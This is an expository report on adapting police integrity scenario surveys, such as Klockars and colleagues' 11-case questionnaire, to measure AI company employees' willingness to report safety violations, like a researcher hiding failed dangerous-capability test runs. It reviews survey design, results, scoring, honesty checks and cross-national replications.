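# Measuring willingness to report safety violations inside AI companies with scenario-based integrity surveys

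## What a scenario survey measures, and why it might be used in an AI company

A scenario survey is a questionnaire that describes invented cases of wrongdoing at work and asks employees how they judge each case and whether they would report it. Researchers developed the method mainly among police officers. At a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), one case might read like this:

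> A researcher is testing whether an unreleased AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under company rules, staff may use the model more widely only if it scores below a set limit. The first score is above the limit. The researcher changes some minor settings and reruns the test until, on the fourth run, the score is below the limit. The researcher files that score and does not mention the other three.

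In this dangerous-capability test, a low score counts as a pass because it suggests that the model can give little harmful help. Scores vary from run to run, so dropping the unwelcome ones makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a model is too capable but has a one-in-five chance of scoring below the limit on any run. One run would wrongly clear it 20% of the time. With four independent runs, the chance that at least one falls below the limit is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

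After reading the case, employees would answer questions such as these:

1. How serious do you think this conduct is?
2. How serious do most of your colleagues think it is?
3. Does it break company policy?
4. What discipline, if any, should the researcher face?
5. What discipline would the researcher in fact face?
6. Would you report the researcher?
7. Would most of your colleagues report the researcher?

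The list adapts the seven questions that US police officers answered in *The Measurement of Police Integrity* (Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues, 2000). The two questions on discipline each have six possible answers, from no discipline to dismissal, and the other five use a scale from 1 to 5.

The invented case is called a scenario, or vignette. Everyone who takes the survey reads the same facts, so if two teams answer differently, it isn't because they had different incidents in mind. The sixth question measures own willingness, meaning how likely respondents say they would be to report the conduct. The seventh measures perceived peer willingness, meaning how likely they think most of their colleagues would be to report it. If 80% of a team say they would report the researcher and only 30% expect the same of most colleagues, the gap could mean that some respondents overstate their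 own willingness or that the team underestimates its members, and the two percentages alone can't show which.

A code of silence is an informal workplace norm against reporting colleagues' misconduct. Klockars and colleagues note that the code may cover only petty corruption in one police agency and the most serious corruption in another, and that it may protect some colleagues and not others. People also keep quiet where no such norm exists. An engineer who notices the three missing scores may not know that the rules require all of them, or may think the lapse trivial. The questions about seriousness, policy and discipline are there partly to separate these cases, because a company would respond to ignorance of a rule with training but would need a quite different response to a norm against reporting.

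### What counts as reporting

The sixth question doesn't define "report." The engineer might tell the researcher that all four scores have to go into the file. This is peer intervention, which means challenging or stopping a colleague directly instead of filing a report. Someone who would certainly do this might still answer "definitely not" to the sixth question, and a reader of the results could mistake that answer for indifference.

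Internal reporting means raising a concern through a manager, hotline, safety officer or board channel inside the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff and contractors to raise safety worries first in ordinary working discussions. It also offers them the Compliance team and a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff a choice of recipients for reports that the company has not followed the policy, including the officer who runs it and an executive who does not answer to that officer.

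External whistleblowing means taking a matter to a regulator, a legislator, the press or another outside body. Legal protection can depend on which body the employee chooses and on the employee's job. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who take serious concerns to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, but it does not list newspapers. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include an engineer on the testing team but not a salesperson. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff.

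Some proposed reporting routes start inside the company and lead outside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside AI developers take a significant concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety. If the problem is particularly serious or stays unresolved, it would go to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. An employee might be willing to take only the first of these steps.

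### Attitude, intention, reporting and misconduct

People can easily confuse four quantities when they talk about measuring a company's integrity, and the example of the missing test scores helps distinguish them.

- An attitude to a rule is what a person thinks of it. The engineer believes that leaving out failed runs is a serious matter and deserves discipline.
- A stated intention to report is what the person says they would do. The engineer ticks "definitely yes" beside the sixth question.
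- Actual reporting is what people do when a real case occurs, with a real colleague at the next desk and perhaps a release date the following week.
- The amount of misconduct is how often researchers at the company do in fact leave out failed runs, whether or not anyone notices.

A scenario survey measures only attitudes and stated intentions, both the respondent's own and those the respondent attributes to colleagues. It has no questions about events that have happened. Klockars and colleagues state that their police survey does not measure the extent of corruption in any agency or identify corrupt or honest officers. They avoided asking about real corruption because they thought officers were unlikely to disclose it, whether their own or a colleague's, even if promised confidentiality. Officers can give an opinion about an invented officer without incriminating anyone.

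Each of the four can change without the others. An employee may think a rule is important and still not want to be the one who reports a friend. Another may fully intend to report, then convince herself when it happens that the fourth run was the sound one. Researchers have to test empirically whether stated intentions predict conduct, because the wording of a questionnaire cannot settle it.

Counts of actual reports are also a poor guide to the amount of misconduct. The number of reports a company receives is roughly the number of violations, times the share that somebody notices, times the share of those that somebody reports. If a company has 100 violations in a year, and colleagues notice half and report a tenth of what they notice, it receives five reports. A company with 10 violations, where colleagues notice half and report every one they notice, also receives five. A survey of willingness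 would provide information only about the share of noticed violations that people report, so even perfectly honest answers would not show how many violations had taken place.

### Three terms for judging the answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good. In a safety survey, it would lead staff to overstate their own willingness to report violations, and the effect may be stronger if they suspect that managers will read the results or that the company will publish them.

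A survey has content validity if its scenarios cover the kinds of misconduct that matter. In all but one of the police cases that Klockars and colleagues wrote, the officer acts for personal gain, as when he keeps cash from a lost wallet. The researcher in the opening scenario takes no money and may only want to avoid a delay, so an AI company could not reuse the police cases just by changing the job titles.

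A survey has criterion validity if its scores agree with independent evidence of what they are meant to indicate. Such evidence is hard to find in this field. Most corruption is never recorded, so Klockars and colleagues regard official figures as a measure of how actively an agency fights corruption, not how much it has. A company's record of upheld safety complaints has the same weakness, because more thorough investigators will uphold more complaints.

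### Safety frameworks and safety violations

The rules that staff might break come from several sources. One is the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and for deciding when staff may train a model further, use it or release it. California calls this document a "frontier AI framework" and requires one from every large frontier developer, a category that includes companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

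Anthropic's policy, for example, names capabilities that call for stronger precautions, including the ability to give people with only a basic technical education significant help with a chemical or biological weapon. The company also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, explain why it is going ahead despite those risks, and have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

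In this report, a safety violation occurs when people at an AI company break a law, the company's safety framework or an internal safety rule. The overlap between these categories changed in 2025. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company could release a model without following its own safety protocol and break no law. Three months later, California made it unlawful for large frontier developers to depart from their own frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An internal rule, such as a team's instruction to log every test run, may still have no legal force unless the framework depends on it.

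Some violations are much more serious than others. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under an earlier version of its policy, and it still lists them on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Leaving out those techniques can make a model look less capable than it is, as the missing scores do in the opening scenario. But Anthropic recorded the gap in an internal report and judged the added risk to be low. Most people would consider concealment much worse. A survey that used only one kind of case would provide little evidence about willingness to report the other.

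Some things that trouble employees are not violations. Anthropic describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as public targets and "not hard commitments", so missing one breaks no rule. OpenAI asks staff to accept that a decision they dislike may still be sound if people reached it in good faith and after real debate. It treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation, but treats a worry that a model's safeguards are too weak as an "AI safety concern", which leads to a review of whether the right people are deciding on enough information. The opening scenario counts as misconduct if the researcher knew the rule. If the rule was vague about reruns, a respondent could reasonably see the case as a disagreement over method and choose not to report it for that reason, rather than because of a code of silence.

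### Why reports from staff matter

Much of the safety work at AI companies concerns models that nobody outside can examine. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During such a period, a model may already be writing code or helping with research on its successors, and some employees may be using versions without the public product's safety filters.

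The problem continues after release, because staff still use public models for sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore distinguishes unreleased models from "internally deployed" ones, which are used for privileged tasks such as AI research or testing other models, whether or not they are also public. Unreleased models pose a particular difficulty because outsiders may be unable to judge how capable the most advanced ones are, or how much harm a thief could do with one.

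Bommasani and colleagues call the most influential developers extremely opaque on critical topics. They observe that most of what becomes known about developers' practices is what the developers choose or are obliged to disclose, and that employees reveal information only in exceptional circumstances. Legal disclosure requirements also have gaps. California requires a public report when a developer makes a new model available to third parties, but not when the model stays inside the company. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

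In the opening scenario, an outside reader would see at most the fourth score. Only people with access to the test logs could know about the other three, and the company's safeguards depend on those people speaking up. Anthropic's policy explicitly relies on employees in this way. The company commits to giving at least 200 employees the unredacted version of each risk report and notes that they will be able to object if the published version leaves out too much, so how well this check works depends on how willing they are to object.

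Outsiders can assess this willingness by reading company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 rating exercise, took this approach and scored OpenAI 25% on having a strong "speak-up culture", because its framework mentioned a policy for raising concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. OpenAI's policy dated January 2026 offers an anonymous channel and prohibits retaliation. A rater who took it into account would presumably give a higher score, even if no employee had become more willing to report the researcher with the missing test runs. In a scenario survey, employees would be asked whether they would report that researcher.

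## The police questionnaire of the 1990s and its first results

Police researchers turned to invented cases because real corruption is hard to count. When a driver pays an officer half of a speeding fine in cash, both come out ahead, so neither has a reason to complain. Officers often work out of their supervisors' sight, and investigators may not trust the people who do see them. Klockars and colleagues add that police chiefs are reluctant to admit corruption in their own agencies.

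Until late in the twentieth century, most chiefs blamed corruption on "bad apples". They screened applicants carefully and tried to remove corrupt officers before others picked up the habit. In *Police corruption*, Goldstein (1975) urged chiefs to understand the problem more broadly and offered his conclusions as working hypotheses for later research to test. Klockars and colleagues credit him with pioneering an organizational theory of corruption, in which corruption depends on how an agency sets and explains its rules, how hard it works to prevent and punish violations, how strong its code of silence is, and what the surrounding public and politicians expect. Many agencies, for example, forbid free meals on paper while supervisors quietly allow them, so an officer who accepts a free lunch is following the rule his supervisors actually apply. Newburn (1999), in a review for Britain's Home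 Office, also concluded that a few bad apples could not explain police corruption and listed police organizations and police culture among the causes.

Police corruption became easier to study when researchers began to attribute it to the organization rather than to individual officers. They no longer had to find the corrupt officers and could ask ordinary ones what the rules were, how much they cared about them and what misconduct they would tolerate. This practical advantage doesn't show that culture matters more than character.

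### Earlier scenario studies

The earliest forerunner that Klockars and colleagues list is Fishman's *Measuring police corruption* (1978). A questionnaire bearing her name and Robert McCormack's was the main tool of a late-1970s project. According to the John Jay College of Criminal Justice's *Anti-Corruption Management Project* (1980), researchers gave it to officers in six US police departments and then in eight more. The questionnaire had eight short descriptions of misconduct, from accepting a free cup of coffee to taking regular payments from a gambler. Officers marked which acts they would find easy to justify, which would bring discipline if their supervisor found out, and which they would report if they saw a colleague do them.

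Officers in all six of the first departments ranked the eight acts in the same order, with the coffee easiest to justify and the gambler's money hardest. The departments differed in how many of the acts their officers could justify. Later researchers also repeatedly found that police officers largely agree on which offences are worse but disagree on how much to tolerate.

The John Jay College of Criminal Justice team also found officers who disapproved of an act but would not report a colleague for it. In one suburban department, only 3.5% of officers found it easy to justify taking goods from a shop they had found open at night, but 23.3% said they would not report a colleague who did. In a New England city, the police chief took a strong stand against Christmas tips and disciplined officers over them every year. Only 4.9% of officers there found a $10 tip easy to justify, and only 5.9%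 thought they would escape discipline for taking one, but 46% said they would not report a colleague who did.

Two smaller designs compared what officers think is right with what they expect police to do. In a 1992 study, Larry Miller and Michael Braswell gave seven cases to 66 officers in the southern United States and asked both what an officer should do and what they themselves would do. The two sets of answers did not differ significantly when the officers had been in the job for two months, but they did after three years, mostly because the officers' answers about what they would do had changed. In Australia, Gail Huon and colleagues gave 20 scenarios to 683 people, from recruits to commissioned officers. On average, respondents thought a "typical officer" would take the violations less seriously than they did themselves. The Queensland Criminal Justice Commission's *Ethics Surveys of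 First Year Constables* (1999) used scenarios based on the Huon study to track the attitudes of new police.

Martin (1994), in *Illinois Municipal Officers' Perceptions of Police Ethics*, used a more elaborate method, in which the details of a scenario changed from one questionnaire to the next. She surveyed 861 officers, who each rated 35 scenarios for seriousness from 0 to 15 and chose a suitable consequence. In one scenario, an officer comes across a man climbing through a window at night who explains that he has lost his key. The man could be white, black or Hispanic, the area could have almost no crime, a moderate amount or a lot, and the officer could respond in four ways, from doing nothing to pointing a gun. Comparing the 36 resulting versions lets a researcher estimate how much each detail affects officers' judgment. However, few officers read exactly the same story, about 24 per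 version if the versions were distributed evenly.

Martin also asked officers what misconduct they had personally seen in the past year, and many answered. About 80% reported seeing an officer accept free coffee or food, 20.4% reported seeing one use more force than necessary, and 6.7% reported seeing one falsify an arrest report. These figures count somewhat against the view of Klockars and colleagues that officers are unlikely to disclose real misconduct. But the Illinois survey did not require officers to name a colleague or describe an incident. Only 0.1% reported seeing an officer accept payment to overlook a crime, perhaps because such bribes were rare or because officers were careful.

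Researchers also had difficulty getting permission to survey officers. They had planned a parallel survey in Pennsylvania but had to drop it after the Fraternal Order of Police, a police union, objected. The Chicago police, who made up about half of the full-time municipal police in Illinois, declined to take part after similar objections from the union's Chicago branch.

### What the questionnaire contains

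Klockars and colleagues took some of their 11 scenarios from earlier published studies and drew others from their own experience. In the mildest, an officer sells and installs alarms in his spare time, which only gives the appearance of a conflict of interest. The most serious involve bribery and theft. They kept the cases short and left out anything that might make the conduct or the officer's motive ambiguous. They also told respondents to assume that the officer in each case had served for five years, had a satisfactory record and had never been in disciplinary trouble. Otherwise, respondents might have imagined officers with different levels of experience and different disciplinary records.

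The scenarios' plain style makes answers comparable across agencies, but it also makes them less like actual decisions. In real life the motive for misconduct is often unclear, and it can determine whether a colleague speaks up. The scenarios also leave out how the respondent learned of the misconduct, how good the evidence is and whether the officer is a friend.

The seven questions on each case are the ones adapted earlier for the missing test scores. Six of them form three pairs, on seriousness, discipline and reporting, and the seventh is about official policy. The answers on discipline run from 1 to 6: none, verbal reprimand, written reprimand, suspension without pay, demotion and dismissal. The answers on reporting run from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes").

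Klockars and colleagues concluded that a group of officers would report an offence if more than half chose 4 or 5 when asked about their own willingness to report it, and that the group would not if more than half chose 1 or 2. Some results met neither condition. If 30 out of 100 officers chose 1 or 2, 25 chose 3 and 45 chose 4 or 5, there would be no majority for reporting the offence, but no majority for keeping quiet either.

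### How 3,235 officers answered

The survey covered 3,235 officers in 30 US police agencies. The table gives their average answers, with the cases in order of seriousness.

| What the officer does | Seriousness (1–5) | Discipline deserved (1–6) | Discipline expected (1–6) | Own willingness to report (1–5) | Perceived peer willingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an off-duty business in alarms and locks | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.46 |
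| Regularly accepts free meals and small items on his beat | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.37 | 1.94 | 1.82 |
| Accepts holiday gifts of food and drink from local businesses | 2.84 | 2.53 | 2.82 | 2.36 | 2.28 |
| Finds a drunk colleague who has driven into a ditch, takes him home and reports nothing | 3.03 | 2.81 | 3.21 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| With a partner, punches a suspected car thief who is already under control | 4.05 | 3.76 | 4.00 | 3.39 | 3.07 |
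| As supervisor, gives an officer holidays off in return for a car tune-up | 4.18 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.45 | 3.29 |
| Takes 5% of the repair bill for sending crash victims to a body shop | 4.50 | 4.40 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Takes free drinks to ignore a bar that is open too late | 4.54 | 4.02 | 4.08 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Hands in a lost wallet but keeps the cash | 4.85 | 5.09 | 5.03 | 4.23 | 3.96 |
| Takes half of a speeding fine as a bribe | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.86 | 4.19 | 3.92 |
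| Steals a watch from a burgled shop and blames the burglars | 4.95 | 5.66 | 5.57 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

Most officers said they would not report any of the first four cases but would report each of the other seven. A majority also said that one of those four, the off-duty business, did not violate their agency's policy, so there was nothing to report. A code of silence therefore does not explain all four.

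The case of the drunk driver differs in that the officer has himself kept quiet about a colleague, so the sixth question was in effect whether respondents would report someone for not reporting. Most said they would not, even though the most common answer to both questions about discipline, including the one about what the officer deserved, was suspension without pay.

Klockars and colleagues used the two discipline questions to find out whether officers thought their agency's discipline was fair. For each officer and case, they subtracted the expected discipline from the deserved discipline. Suppose an officer thinks that accepting holiday gifts deserves a verbal reprimand (2) but would bring a written one (3). The result is 2 − 3 = −1, which the researchers would classify as too harsh in the officer's view. A positive result means too lenient, and zero means fair. They used only the sign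 because the scale ranks the six penalties but doesn't measure how far apart they are. The step from demotion to dismissal is surely larger than the step from a verbal to a written reprimand, although both count as 1.

In seven of the 11 cases, the great majority of officers found the likely discipline fair. In the other four cases (the free meals, the holiday gifts, the drunk colleague and the beating of the suspect), more than 20% found it too harsh. Most officers would not report three of these four. Officers who think the penalty is too harsh may stay silent to protect a colleague from it, but the survey can't show that this is their reason.

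The measure counts discipline as fair when officers expect the same discipline they think the misconduct deserves. An officer who thinks that accepting free meals deserves no discipline, and expects none, gets a zero, which counts as fair. An agency that ignores misconduct could therefore do very well on this measure if its officers agreed that the misconduct deserved no discipline.

### Scoring the 30 agencies

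Klockars and colleagues compared the 30 agencies by ranking them on their officers' average answer to each question about each case. The ten highest agencies each got 3 points, the middle ten got 2 and the lowest ten got 1. For each question, they then added up an agency's points over the 11 cases, giving a score between 11 and 33. For example, an agency in the top ten on eight cases, the middle ten on two and the bottom ten on one would score (8 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 29.

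They did this for all six paired questions. For the final ranking, they reduced each of the six scores to a 3, 2 or 1 again and added them, which gives a total between 6 and 18. They do not state the cut-offs for this second reduction. They cannot have simply divided the agencies into thirds on every question, because 14 of the 30 got a 3 for officers' own view of seriousness. Seven agencies tied for first place with 18 points.

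The researchers deliberately chose scoring that discards a lot of detail. They could have given each agency between 1 and 30 points on every question about every case, for a total of up to 1,980. (They print the lowest possible total as 330, apparently by mistake, since 11 cases × 6 questions × 1 point is 66.) They rejected that method because it would have magnified tiny differences and created "a false sense of precision."

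Nearly everyone considered the theft of the watch very serious, so the agencies' average ratings could differ only slightly. The two agencies that the researchers compared in detail, ranked 8th and joint 24th overall, averaged 4.97 and 4.79. If the averages of 30 agencies were spread evenly over twice that range, each would be only about 0.01 from the next. In an agency with 100 respondents, one officer who ticked 5 instead of 4 would raise the average by 0.01, enough to move the agency up a rank.

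Sorting agencies into thirds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the tenth and eleventh agencies on a question may be just as close together and still get different points. The scores are also relative, so if officers in all 30 agencies became equally more willing to report, no agency's score would change. And each score describes a whole agency, although Klockars and colleagues expected the code of silence to differ between precincts and work groups. *Expanding the measurement of police integrity* (2016) considered whether agency averages hide such differences.

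### Agency 2 and Agency 23

Klockars and colleagues promised not to name the agencies, but they described two large municipal forces in some detail. Agency 2, which had a national reputation for integrity and welcomed researchers, ranked 8th. Agency 23 had a long history of scandal, and a local newspaper had once called it the most corrupt police department in the country. It tied with four others for 24th place, ahead of only two agencies.

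Officers in the two forces ranked the cases in almost the same order and largely agreed about the gravest ones. The bribe from the speeding driver averaged 4.94 for seriousness in Agency 2 and 4.78 in Agency 23, but officers' own willingness to report it averaged 4.67 and 3.02. For the cash from the lost wallet, seriousness averaged 4.94 and 4.55, and willingness 4.74 and 2.95. Most officers in Agency 2 would report all seven of the more serious cases, while Agency 23 had no case that most officers would report, even the theft of the watch.

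This is probably the study's most useful result. A chief who asked officers only how serious the offenses were would have found that both forces condemned bribery and theft, and might have concluded that neither had much of a problem. An ethics course would have taught Agency 23's officers little about bribery that they didn't already believe.

The agencies also differed on discipline. Officers in Agency 2 expected dismissal in the four most serious cases, while those in Agency 23 expected it only for the theft of the watch. But Agency 23's officers expected somewhat harsher discipline than Agency 2's for the supervisor who traded holidays for a tune-up (3.52 against 3.24).

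The results match the two forces' reputations, which is weak evidence that the questionnaire measures something real. The evidence is weak because the researchers chose this pair to illustrate how agencies differ, and because officers in a notorious department may describe their colleagues to fit its reputation.

### A closer look at three highly ranked agencies

The researchers also used the ranking to choose agencies to visit. In the National Institute of Justice's *Enhancing Police Integrity* (2005), Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and Haberfeld describe their fieldwork in three agencies that had ranked well. Even so, nearly 15% of officers in two of these agencies and almost a third in the other did not know that covering up for a drunk colleague would violate official policy.

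Officers said they kept quiet mainly out of concern for their colleagues, and this concern depended heavily on why the colleague had misbehaved. They would willingly cover for someone who slept on duty after a night with a sick child, but only reluctantly for someone who had partied too much. They went to a supervisor only when the behaviour became chronic or unbearable, or put their own position at risk. The 11 scenarios leave out these circumstances, so respondents have to imagine them or ignore them.

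The researchers attribute the three agencies' relative success to several practices. The agencies punished officers who failed to report misconduct, and fired anyone who lied in an internal investigation, however small the original offence. They accepted anonymous and confidential reports. One secretly rewarded officers who came forward, and two regularly moved new supervisors between teams to keep loyalties from becoming too strong. These explanations are plausible, but the National Institute of Justice report describes no similar fieldwork in low-ranked agencies, some of which may have had the same rules on paper, or even in practice.

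It also sets out what a chief should do with each kind of answer. The chief should teach a rule that officers don't know, and explain the reasons for one they know but don't support. If officers think the discipline is unfair, the chief should either change it or correct a false impression of it. For officers who know and support the rule but still won't report violations, the only advice is to find ways to get them to report.

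### Which agencies took part

The 30 agencies were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could get access to them rather than at random. They included no state police, only one sheriff's agency and only one county force. The sample overrepresented the Northeast and had no agencies from the West, Northwest or Midwest. About 60% of the officers worked in forces with more than 500 sworn members, so the averages in the table mostly describe big-city police.

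Some agencies refused to take part, even though the researchers had promised to keep each agency's participation confidential and to ask only for opinions. Klockars and colleagues suspect that some were afraid of what the survey might reveal. If so, the worst agencies were the most likely to be missing, and the results make American police look more willing to report than they were. Several seriously troubled agencies did take part, because senior officers or union officials there used their influence to arrange it, but we don't know how far this made up for the refusals.

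The summary of the 30-agency study also gives no response rate within agencies, so a reader can't tell whether the officers who filled in the questionnaire were typical of their agencies. Martin, by comparison, drew a random sample of officers outside Chicago and got answers from 83.4% of those she could reach.

These limitations affect the contrast between Agency 2 and Agency 23 less than they affect the national averages. If many officers in each agency answered, and the two groups answered so differently, the difference needs an explanation whatever other agencies are like. The study offers little evidence about how many American police agencies resemble either one.

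### Did the officers answer honestly?

To encourage honest answers, Klockars and colleagues asked only about attitudes and promised confidentiality, though they admitted that police are "naturally suspicious of such promises." For background, they asked for rank, length of service, type of assignment and whether the respondent was a supervisor, but left out age, race, gender and ethnicity because the combination might have identified someone. These steps should have reduced officers' fear of getting into trouble, but they would do less about social desirability bias, which can affect people even when they are sure that nobody will find out who they are.

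At the end of the survey, the researchers also asked officers directly about honesty. 84.4% said that most officers would answer honestly, and 97.8% said that they had done so themselves. The researchers excluded the answers of the other 2.2%, which would be about 71 people in a group of 3,235. This check removes people who admit to lying, but an officer who exaggerated his willingness to report would presumably also say he had been honest.

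Their statistical argument is more ambitious. The order of the 11 cases was nearly the same on all six questions, and Klockars and colleagues argue that any substantial manipulation would have disturbed these correlations. The averages in the table can be used to see how strong the agreement was. Ranked by own willingness to report, the cases come in the same order as by seriousness, except that three pairs of neighbours change places: the holiday gifts and the drunk colleague, the kickback and the free drinks, and the wallet and the bribe. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is

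ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1),

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases. Each of the six displaced cases has moved by one place, so Σd² = 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/1,320, or about 0.97.

But a rank correlation depends only on order, so false answers affect it only if they change the order of the cases. Suppose that officers exaggerated their own willingness to report by an average of half a point in every case except the off-duty business, which is already near the bottom of the scale. The true average would be 2.89 instead of 3.39 for the beating, and 2.95 instead of 3.45 for the supervisor's tune-up. Both would be below the midpoint, and the finding that most officers would report them might well be wrong. The cases would still be in the same order, and the correlation would still be 0.97.

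The researchers' own data contain large differences that leave the ranking of cases unchanged. Agencies 2 and 23 ranked the cases alike but differed by more than a point and a half on willingness to report a bribe. The team also surveyed 1,649 officers in Croatia. Klockars, Ivkovich and colleagues (1997) report in *Measurement of Police Integrity, Final Report* that Croatian and American officers agreed on which offences were worse, but that the Croatians considered misconduct less serious and had a stronger code of silence. Since real differences between forces and countries can leave the order intact, exaggeration can too.

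For the same reason, the correlations only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that all six questions measured one thing, the degree of intolerance for corruption. Officers in Agency 23 strongly condemned bribery but were lukewarm about reporting it. Treating the two answers as measures of a single attitude would hide this gap, which was the most unusual thing about the agency.

Klockars and colleagues have a better reply to the suspicion that officers exaggerated. An officer risks nothing by calling free meals a very serious matter. Saying that they should lead to suspension is riskier, because administrators might take the answer as a recommendation and the officer might one day face the penalty. This risk discourages exaggeration on the discipline question more than on the reporting question, since officers could give an honest opinion about penalties and still overstate their willingness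 to report. The discipline answers nevertheless give some independent support to the contrast between the two forces. On the discipline that a bribe deserves, Agency 2 averaged 5.02 and Agency 23 averaged 4.44.

The officers' frankness also supports the researchers' findings. Most said they would not report a colleague who had covered up for a drunk driver, and in Agency 23 there was no majority for reporting theft. Officers who were simply giving the most respectable answer would not have said this, so any exaggeration must have been partial. It may also have varied from one force to another.

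Officers' estimates of their colleagues' willingness to report offer a rough way to allow for officers overstating their own, since people have less reason to flatter others than themselves. Across the whole sample, own willingness was higher than perceived peer willingness in ten of the 11 cases, and the gap was widest for the beating of the suspect. For that case, own and perceived peer willingness averaged 4.02 and 3.44 in Agency 2, and 2.53 and 2.38 in Agency 23. The gap may be wider in Agency 2 because officers there felt more pressure to present themselves as willing to report, although they may also have underestimated one another. Using the estimates of colleagues reduces the difference between the two agencies from 1.49 points to 1.06, so about 70% of it remains.

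## Replications, country comparisons and repeated surveys, 2000 to 2018

The contrast between Agency 2 and Agency 23 came from one survey in one country. Over the next two decades, researchers used the questionnaire in other countries, repeated similar surveys in the same police service, and studied how officers who would report a colleague differ from those who wouldn't. Kutnjak Ivković (2015), in *Studying Police Misconduct and Police Integrity*, counted 23 countries where the questionnaire had been used.

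### Fourteen countries

Klockars, Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld published the main early comparison in *The Contours of Police Integrity* (2004). It covers Austria, Britain, Canada, Croatia, Finland, Hungary, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Poland, Slovenia, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. In five of these countries, fellow officers would not be very likely to report any of the 11 cases, even the theft of the watch. In nine, they would not be certain to report an officer who took a bribe from a speeding driver. Colleagues could not be relied on in any of the countries to report an officer who accepted free drinks to ignore a bar that stayed open late, or one who beat a suspect already under control.

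These results measure how willing officers thought their peers were to report, not how willing they were themselves. Kutnjak Ivković quotes a passage from the book that names Croatia, Hungary, Pakistan, Poland and South Africa as countries with an especially strong code of silence, presumably the same five. At the other extreme, Kutnjak Ivković, Maskály and colleagues (2022) report in *Police Code of Silence in Times of Change* that the code protected only a minority of the cases in about a third of the countries.

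Officers in most countries ranked the cases in much the same order of seriousness. The clearest exception was the case of an officer who drives a drunk colleague home and reports nothing. Kutnjak Ivković, Cajner Mraović and Borovec (2016) note in *Does Community Policing Matter for Police Integrity?* that this case ranked among the most serious in three countries and among the least serious in four. They attribute the difference to different attitudes to drink-driving.

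The researchers had tried to make the scenarios mean the same thing everywhere. They set the bribe at half the fine and the watch at about two days' pay, because a fixed sum would have been worth far more in some countries than in others. Some details still had to change. Police officers in Pakistan typically don't own cars, so the scenarios there involved motorbikes. In Poland, where bars have no clear closing time, the bartender served minors instead of serving drinks after hours.

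Differences in the rules were harder to remove. A later 10-country study used a second version of the questionnaire, with more cases of violence and a falsified report. According to Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues, close to 90% of the Australian officers in that study thought that minor misconduct such as accepting free meals or verbally abusing citizens broke the rules, but only 3% of the Thai officers did. A Thai officer who wouldn't report a free meal may therefore not think it breaks the rules.

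The samples also varied in quality. Croatia and Slovenia had representative national samples, but the Pakistani and Dutch officers came from particular regions or cities, and the British officers came from a single force in the south of England. Agency 2 and Agency 23 differed so much within one country that a single force can't be assumed to represent a nation. Sauerman and Haberfeld later compared officers in Australia, Croatia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States, and found that the country still made a strong difference in most scenarios after controlling for many other factors. The differences are therefore less likely to come only from the mix of officers who answered, but these controls can't correct for an unusual choice of forces.

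### Repeated surveys in Queensland

The Criminal Justice Commission in Queensland, Australia, which received complaints against police, regularly surveyed officers in the same police service from 1995. *Monitoring the Ethical Climate of Organisations* (Ede and Legosz, 2002) describes the series, including results for first-year constables that go back to 1994.

The survey had ten scenarios. In one, an officer waiting in a burgled shop pockets a torn packet of cigarettes. In another, an officer writes down an incriminating sentence that a rape suspect never said. Respondents rated the seriousness of each case from 1 to 10, giving their own view and guessing the views of a typical officer, the police hierarchy and the public.

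Respondents then imagined that a very reliable source outside the police had told them about the incident, with names and dates, but didn't want to take it further. They could tick one or more responses: do nothing, speak to the officer, mention it informally to a senior officer, report it to the police service, or report it to the Commission. This wording specifies how the respondent found out and what counts as reporting, which the Klockars questionnaire leaves open. However, Ede and Legosz then put the answers into two groups. They counted an informal word with a senior officer as willingness to take official action, and speaking only to the officer concerned as "unwillingness to act", the same as doing nothing.

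The respondents were 344 recruits, 692 first-year constables with three to eight months in the field, and 81 experienced officers with an average of 8.6 years' service. Recruits were the most willing to take official action in every scenario. First-year constables and experienced officers differed significantly in only one scenario, although the experienced officers generally thought the conduct less serious. Ede and Legosz suggest that new officers quickly absorb an informal code of silence. The lower willingness among first-year constables is consistent with this, but the three groups were different people, and with only 81 experienced officers the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the first-year constables.

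The constables belonged to eight intakes between 1994 and 2000. In most scenarios, later intakes rated the misconduct as more serious and were more willing to take official action. Ede and Legosz show the trend in graphs but do not give the percentages. They thought willingness was still low enough that "considerable work" remained.

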